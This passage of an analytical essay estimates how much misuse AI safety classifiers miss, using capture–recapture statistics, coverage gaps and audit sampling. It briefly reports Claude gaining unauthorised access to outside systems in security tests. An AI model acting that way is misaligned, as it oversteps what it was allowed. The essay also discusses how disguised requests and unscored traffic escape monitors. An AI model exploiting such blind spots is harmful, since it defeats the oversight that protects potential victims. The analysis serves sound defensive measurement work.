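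Such a rule would miss someone who makes a single dangerous request. If a few heavy users account for most of the misuse, the company could catch most misuse conversations but only a small share of the people misusing the service.

### Misuse that only one detector found

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. 凤凰网 gives two examples. One business customer committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to automate scams.

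Any confirmed misuse that only the second detector finds raises the lower bound on the first detector's false-negative rate (FNR). Suppose the company in the running example adds a second detector, and reviewers read everything it flags. They confirm 2,000 cases, of which the first detector had already caught 1,600:

| | Second detector caught | Second detector missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector caught | 1,600 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
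| First detector missed | 400 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 2,000 | unknown | unknown |

The company now knows of 3,400 cases, and the first detector missed 400 of them. The detector's FNR is therefore at least 400 / 3,400, or 11.8%. This lower bound doesn't require any assumption about how the detectors work, and it rules out a claim that the first detector misses only 10% of misuse. As with tips from outsiders, the upper bound stays at about 99.97%.

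The lower bound depends on the reviewers being right. If the second detector had a false-positive rate of 1%, the reviewers would have to read about 100,000 harmless conversations. Mistaking one in 1,000 of these for misuse would add about 100 false cases, nearly all of them among the 400 that only the second detector found. With 300 real cases instead of 400, the lower bound would be 9.1%.

The miss rate also depends on whether the company counts conversations or accounts. If all 400 extra cases came from one account, the first detector would have missed at least 11.8% of misuse conversations, but possibly only one account.

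Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a similar result for cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had left out, so the search had missed at least one incident in four.

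Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all the known incidents is a good sign, but four is a small number. A scan that missed half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four.

### Capture–recapture

Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. Later they catch 50 fish and find that 10 have tags. Since a fifth of the second catch has tags, probably about a fifth of all the fish do, so the lake holds about 500. Researchers also use this method to estimate how many people have a disease, by comparing two incomplete lists of patients.

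In the running example, the first detector caught 1,600 of the 2,000 cases that the second one found, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all misuse, the total is

N = 3,000 × 2,000 / 1,600 = 3,750

The first detector then missed 750 cases, a false negative rate of 20%. The second detector found 400 of those, and both detectors missed the other 350.

This treats the second detector's findings as a test set of real misuse. The company doesn't need to invent requests, but it has to assume that the detectors are independent, meaning the second is just as likely to catch a case whether or not the first caught it.

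With so many shared cases, the 95% confidence interval for the FNR would be about 19% to 21% if each case was caught or missed independently. But cases from the same account often have the same wording, so a detector may catch all of them or none. If the 400 extra cases came from one customer and that customer had used another service, the second detector would have found only the 1,600 shared cases, and the estimated FNR would have been zero.

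### Replacing independence with an odds ratio

The dependence between two detectors can be expressed as an odds ratio. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) defines it as

ψ = (caught by both × missed by both) / (caught only by first × caught only by second)

The ratio is the odds that the second detector catches a case the first caught, divided by the odds that it catches a case the first missed. It equals 1 if the detectors are independent and is higher if they tend to catch and miss the same cases. Rearranging the formula gives the number of cases that both missed:

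Missed by both = ψ × 1,400 × 400 / 1,600 = 350ψ

| Odds ratio (ψ) | Missed by both | Total misuse | First detector's FNR | FNR of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,400 | 11.8% | 0% |
| 1 (independence) | 350 | 3,750 | 20% | 9% |
| 2 | 700 | 4,100 | 27% | 17% |
| 5 | 1,750 | 5,150 | 42% | 34% |
| 10 | 3,500 | 6,900 | 57% | 51% |
| 100 | 35,000 | 38,400 | 92% | 91% |

If the odds ratio is 10, there are 6,900 cases of misuse, and the first detector misses about 57% of them. The second detector catches 53% of the misuse that the first detector caught but only 10% of the misuse that the first detector missed. The claim that the first detector's FNR is at most 50% has a breakdown value of about 7.4.

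The known counts of 1,600, 1,400 and 400 fit every row equally well, so the company can't use them to choose between the rows. It can instead set limits on ψ and report the resulting range of FNRs, as *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) proposes. If ψ is between 1 and 10, the FNR is between 20% and 57%, before allowing for sampling error.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) tries different odds ratios in a human rights application and finds that even fairly strong dependence changes the estimated total by less than a factor of ten. That may be acceptable for a rough count of the people affected. But for the AI company, multiplying the total of 3,750 by ten would raise the FNR from 20% to 92%.

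An odds ratio of 10 is not extreme. For biology, OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 monitors imply an odds ratio of about 12 between checks on prompts and checks on answers, and for cybersecurity they imply a ratio in the hundreds. Both checks are part of the same system, so the ratio for two separately built detectors could be lower.

### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

Suppose that 3,750 of the 6,900 cases are in plain wording, and that the first detector catches 80% of these and the second independently catches 53%. The other 3,150 are in disguised wording that neither detector catches. The detectors would then find 3,000 and 2,000 cases, with 1,600 in common, as in the example. The capture–recapture estimate of 3,750 would be right for the plainly worded misuse but would leave out all the disguised misuse.

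Medical researchers have the same problem. According to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017), patients on one list are often more likely than others to be on a second, which makes the estimated total too low. For example, hospital and laboratory records are both likely to include a patient with severe symptoms, but may both miss one with mild symptoms.

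Anthropic's detectors could share blind spots. Its other classifiers are also Claude models, and in Karne's experiment even monitors from different developers usually missed the same requests. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that self-assessment also relies on the same model a jailbreak may have just worked on. A separate classifier may understand less, but it is isolated from the prompt that persuaded Claude to cooperate. O'Shei expects companies to pair self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't bypass.

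The detectors can also become more alike when the company uses one to improve the other, as Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic has done. Suppose the company in the running example retrained its first detector on the 400 cases that only the second had found, then ran it again on the same conversations. If it now caught those 400 as well as its original 3,000, it would have caught all 2,000 of the second detector's cases, and capture–recapture would estimate its FNR as zero. But if both detectors had missed another 3,500 cases, its true FNR would be 51%.

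To prevent the estimate from improving automatically, the company could keep some of the second detector's findings out of training and test the first detector only on those. This wouldn't remove blind spots that the detectors already share.

### Comparing similar cases

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives the example of two regions with equal populations, where one list mostly covers the first region and the other mostly covers the second. Few people are on both lists, so the population looks larger than it is.

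The same could happen with specialised detectors. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of hacking and 1,000 of fraud. One detector catches 90% of the hacking and 10% of the fraud, and the other does the reverse. Each catches 1,000 cases, and they have only 180 in common, so the estimated total is 1,000 × 1,000 / 180, or about 5,600, when the true total is 2,000. Estimating each type separately solves the problem. For hacking, the detectors catch 900 and 100 cases and have 90 in common, which gives the correct total of 1,000.

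This requires the detectors to be independent only among cases with the same recorded traits, such as topic, language and account type. But the company can't group conversations by whether the user disguised a harmful request, because it doesn't know which users did.

### Adding a third source

A third source of confirmed cases can show how strongly the two detectors depend on each other. Suppose outside investigators give the company 500 confirmed cases from the same traffic:

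| | Cases from the third source | Other known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both detectors | 160 | 1,440 |
| Caught only by the first | 140 | 1,260 |
| Caught only by the second | 40 | 360 |
| Missed by both | 160 | unknown |

The company knows all four numbers for the 500 cases, so it can calculate the odds ratio as 160 × 160 / (140 × 40), or about 4.6. If the ratio is the same for misuse that the third source did not find, both detectors missed about 1,440 more cases (4.6 × 1,260 × 360 / 1,440). That brings the total to 5,000 and the first detector's FNR to 40%, twice the estimate that assumes the detectors are independent.

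Stephen Fienberg proposed a general model for several lists in 1972. It allows any two lists to be dependent, but with three lists it usually assumes that the dependence between two of them is the same whether or not a case is on the third. That assumption would be wrong if some kinds of misuse escape all three sources. A third Claude-based detector would therefore add less information than a source that works differently.

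### Which sources might be more independent

Human investigators could serve as the second detector. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's Threat Intelligence team identified the operations it describes, but it presents them as especially notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. In another analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had identified through automated safeguards and the team's investigations and banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026.

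To use these as two separate lists, a company would have to record every way it discovered each account. Investigators who start from a classifier's flags will mostly find accounts that the classifier had already caught, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated FNR too low. If the company bans accounts as soon as the classifier flags them, investigators may never look at those accounts, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

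Evidence of harm outside the chatbot, such as complaints from scam victims or malware found on a company's computers, may be more independent. A request worded so that both detectors miss it could still lead to a scam that somebody reports to the police. But these sources leave out attempts that failed or that nobody noticed, and it may be hard to match a complaint to a conversation. Reports from the chatbot's own users are easier to match, but they have the same selection problem as the ten reported conversations.

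A random sample is independent of both detectors by design, and even a fairly small one can test whether the detectors are independent of each other. Suppose the company reviews a random sample of 10,000 conversations that the first detector did not flag. If the two detectors are independent and the first missed 750 cases, the sample will contain 0.75 cases on average. If the odds ratio is 10 and the first detector missed 3,900, the average is 3.9. The chance of finding three or more cases is about 4% if the detectors are independent and about 75% if the odds ratio is 10.

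## Conversations that are never scored or whose labels never return

In the running example, the classifier scores all 10,000,000 conversations and the company sees every reviewer's verdict. In practice, some conversations bypass the classifier, and some business customers share neither their conversations nor the verdicts with the company.

### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic uses contractors, hired and vetted by outside vendors, to talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. The company disclosed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any of this traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations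 rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the classifiers' blocking and the logging of anything they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. The review queue would have looked the same if none of the 50,000 contractors had ever asked about biological weapons.

Anthropic discovered the gap in April 2026. To find out what it had missed, it had to go back to the raw transcripts. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in everything people had sent on these platforms during the eleven months:

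| Source of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic found no concerning misuse in the last 62. This is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 can recognise misuse. The red-teaming transcripts matter too, because an attacker's requests would have looked like part of a red-teamer's job. Constantin reports that, by Anthropic's own account, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

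Anthropic also argues that a few exchanges wouldn't help anyone much, because building a biological weapon would take repeated help over weeks. If so, Sonnet 5 had many chances to detect the misuse. Even if it detects only one harmful exchange in ten, it would miss all of 50 harmful exchanges only about 0.5% of the time, provided that its misses are independent. They might not be independent if the person disguised every request in the same way. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) doubts Anthropic's argument, because an attacker might be stuck on one problem that a single answer could solve.

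According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026), the February risk report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, but to no higher than "low". Anthropic's main worry, which thezvi shares, was that similar gaps could remain undiscovered.

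### Coverage

A classifier can catch only the misuse that passes through it. Let r be its recall on the conversations it scores, and c its coverage, the share of all misuse that is in those conversations. As with the two stages of a monitoring system, the shares multiply:

Overall recall = r × c

With 80% recall on scored conversations and 90% coverage, overall recall is 72% and the false-negative rate (FNR) is 28%. Coverage of the contractors' traffic was zero, so recall there was also zero, regardless of the classifier's quality.

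Coverage is a share of misuse, not of traffic. A company can usually calculate from its logs what share of its traffic the classifier scored, but to know c it would have to know how much misuse there was in the rest. Suppose the classifier in the running example scored 9,900,000 conversations, or 99%, and caught 3,000 of the 3,750 cases among them. Its FNR then depends on the other 100,000 conversations:

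| Misuse among the 100,000 unscored conversations | Coverage (c) | Overall recall | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| 38 (same rate as scored traffic) | 99% | 79% | 21% |
| 417 | 90% | 72% | 28% |
| 3,750 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 4% | 3% | 97% |

Coverage equals 99% only if misuse is as common in unscored traffic as elsewhere. It could be less common there, for instance if the unscored conversations come from customers the company has vetted. Anthropic exempts some users from its blocking classifiers. But misuse could also be far more common in unscored traffic, because people who find a route around the classifier have a reason to keep using that route.

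A company can monitor much of its traffic overall but very little of the traffic where incidents occur. Anthropic, for example, monitors its own internal traffic for misbehaviour by its models. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text produced by agent software passed through one of the monitors at some point. Yet the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise another of its risk ratings all happened in a kind of traffic of which the monitor checked only 0.2%. If that 0.2% is a random sample, Anthropic can estimate the total by counting each incident it finds as 500, but it can't do this for traffic that never reaches the monitor.

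The worst-case bounds on the FNR already allow for unscored conversations, since nobody flagged those either. But the bounds can become too narrow if a company tightens them using evidence from scored traffic alone. A test set, for example, measures r but gives no information about c. An audit sample can have the same problem. If reviewers found no misuse among 10,000 unflagged conversations that the classifier had scored, the FNR for scored traffic would be at most 50%. Adding the 100,000 unscored conversations, all of which could be misuse, raises the upper bound to 97%. To avoid this, the company has to draw its sample from a list of all conversations, such as billing or server records, rather than from the classifier's log.

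### Customers who keep their own data

Some businesses insist on zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the model's responses. Anthropic restricted this option in June 2026, when it began requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models. It already stored consumer chats. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

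Anthropic's compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which entered public beta in November 2026, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Conversations stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords.

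When they find something, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train its models or classifiers. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all the data stays in that provider's environment.

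Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that flags go directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. It doesn't describe a step where they report back whether a flag was correct. Anthropic may be able to count the flags where it runs the detection itself, but that count doesn't show how many were correct.

EFS should still catch misuse that a check of single requests would miss, and the customer's staff may judge a flag better than an outsider could, since they know which activity the customer has authorised. The loss is in measurement. Suppose customers with such an arrangement account for 4,000,000 of the invented service's conversations and 4,000 of its flags. The company's own reviewers read the other 6,000 flags and confirm 1,800:

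| Quantity | 6,000,000 conversations reviewed by the company | 4,000,000 conversations reviewed by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 0.1% | 0.1%, if the company receives a count |
| Precision | 30% | 0% to 100% |
| Misuse caught | 1,800 | 0 to 4,000 |
| Prevalence | at least 0.03% | no lower limit above zero |
| FNR | 0% to 99.97% | 0% to 100% |

The company doesn't even know the classifier's precision on the customers' traffic, so it can't tell whether a lower threshold would find more misuse or only more false alarms. It also can't use capture–recapture, because it doesn't know which cases two detectors both caught.

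The company could assume that 30% of flags are correct for these customers too, but a bank's traffic may be very different from a consumer's. If the customers reported only how many cases they had confirmed, say 1,200, the company would know that the classifier had caught 3,000 cases in total, but the upper bound on the FNR would hardly change. Even if a clean audit of the other 6,000,000 conversations showed an FNR of at most 50% there, the nearly 4,000,000 unaudited conversations would keep the bound for the whole service above 99.9%.

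This arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, as when someone has stolen an employee's password. If the customer itself is misusing the model, the flags go to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should make misuse by the customer less likely.

How long a company keeps transcripts also matters when it discovers a gap late. Anthropic could examine eleven months of contractor exchanges because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it could have checked only the last month. EFS customers set their own retention policies, so how far back anyone could look would depend on the customer.

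### Privacy and random samples

An audit sample would lower the upper bound, but someone would have to read conversations they have no reason to suspect. If one unflagged conversation in 3,000 is misuse, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about three cases, and the rest will be from people who did nothing wrong. Reading flagged conversations also invades people's privacy, but the flag gives reviewers a reason to read them.

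The harmless conversations can be very personal. Drawing on leaked documents and real prompts, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people were reading ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these contained sensitive personal information. A random audit would have a different purpose but would expose the same kind of material. Businesses also face legal obstacles. Anthropic's customers told it that rules tightly govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports.

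One option is to have a model read the conversations, as Anthropic did when it searched 481 million of its own transcripts for cybersecurity incidents. A first scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed.

How much automated labelling lowers the upper bound on the classifier's FNR depends on how much of the misuse the company can trust the labeller to recognise. Suppose a model reads a random 100,000 unflagged conversations and marks none as misuse. If it recognises all misuse, the FNR is at most 9%. If it recognises half, the upper bound is 17%, and if it recognises a tenth, 50%. Measuring the model's recall requires examples of the misuse that the classifier misses, and finding those may require people to read private conversations. The model will also raise some false alarms, which can outnumber the real misuse and inflate the estimate if nobody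 is allowed to check them.

Companies can also publish totals without revealing anyone's conversations. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Most came from matching files against known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that detects new ones. These figures, like those for banned accounts, cover only what the company detected, so they don't lower the upper bound.

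The Anthropic Insights project gives outside researchers groups of similar conversations instead of individual ones. Anthropic staff checked every group for privacy problems before sharing it, and some groups revealed violations of the company's rules. If the classifier had missed those violations, they would raise the lower bound on its FNR. But summaries of common uses could easily leave out something that happens once in 3,000 conversations, so finding no misuse in them wouldn't lower the upper bound. A total can lower it only if it comes from a random sample. The company then needs only the number of conversations reviewed and the number that were misuse, neither of which reveals what anyone wrote.

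Customers could supply those two numbers. Their staff already have permission to read the conversations, and the review could take little work. Suppose the invented service had 100 customers of equal size, and each reviewed 100 of its own unflagged conversations at random, for a combined sample of 10,000. If they found no misuse, the FNR would be at most 50%, the same as if the company had read the conversations itself.

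This works only if customers apply the same definition of misuse and report what they find. Some may prefer not to admit that their employees broke the rules. The company could test customers by hiding invented harmful conversations in the samples, as it could with its own reviewers.

Customers who refuse to take part are a bigger problem. If five of the 100 refused, about 500,000 conversations would go unaudited, and the upper bound would rise from 50% to 99.4%. The company could lower it to about 60% by assuming that the misuse rate among those five is at most ten times the audit's upper limit for the other 95. But customers with something to hide are the most likely to refuse, so the company would need a reason to believe that ten is high enough.
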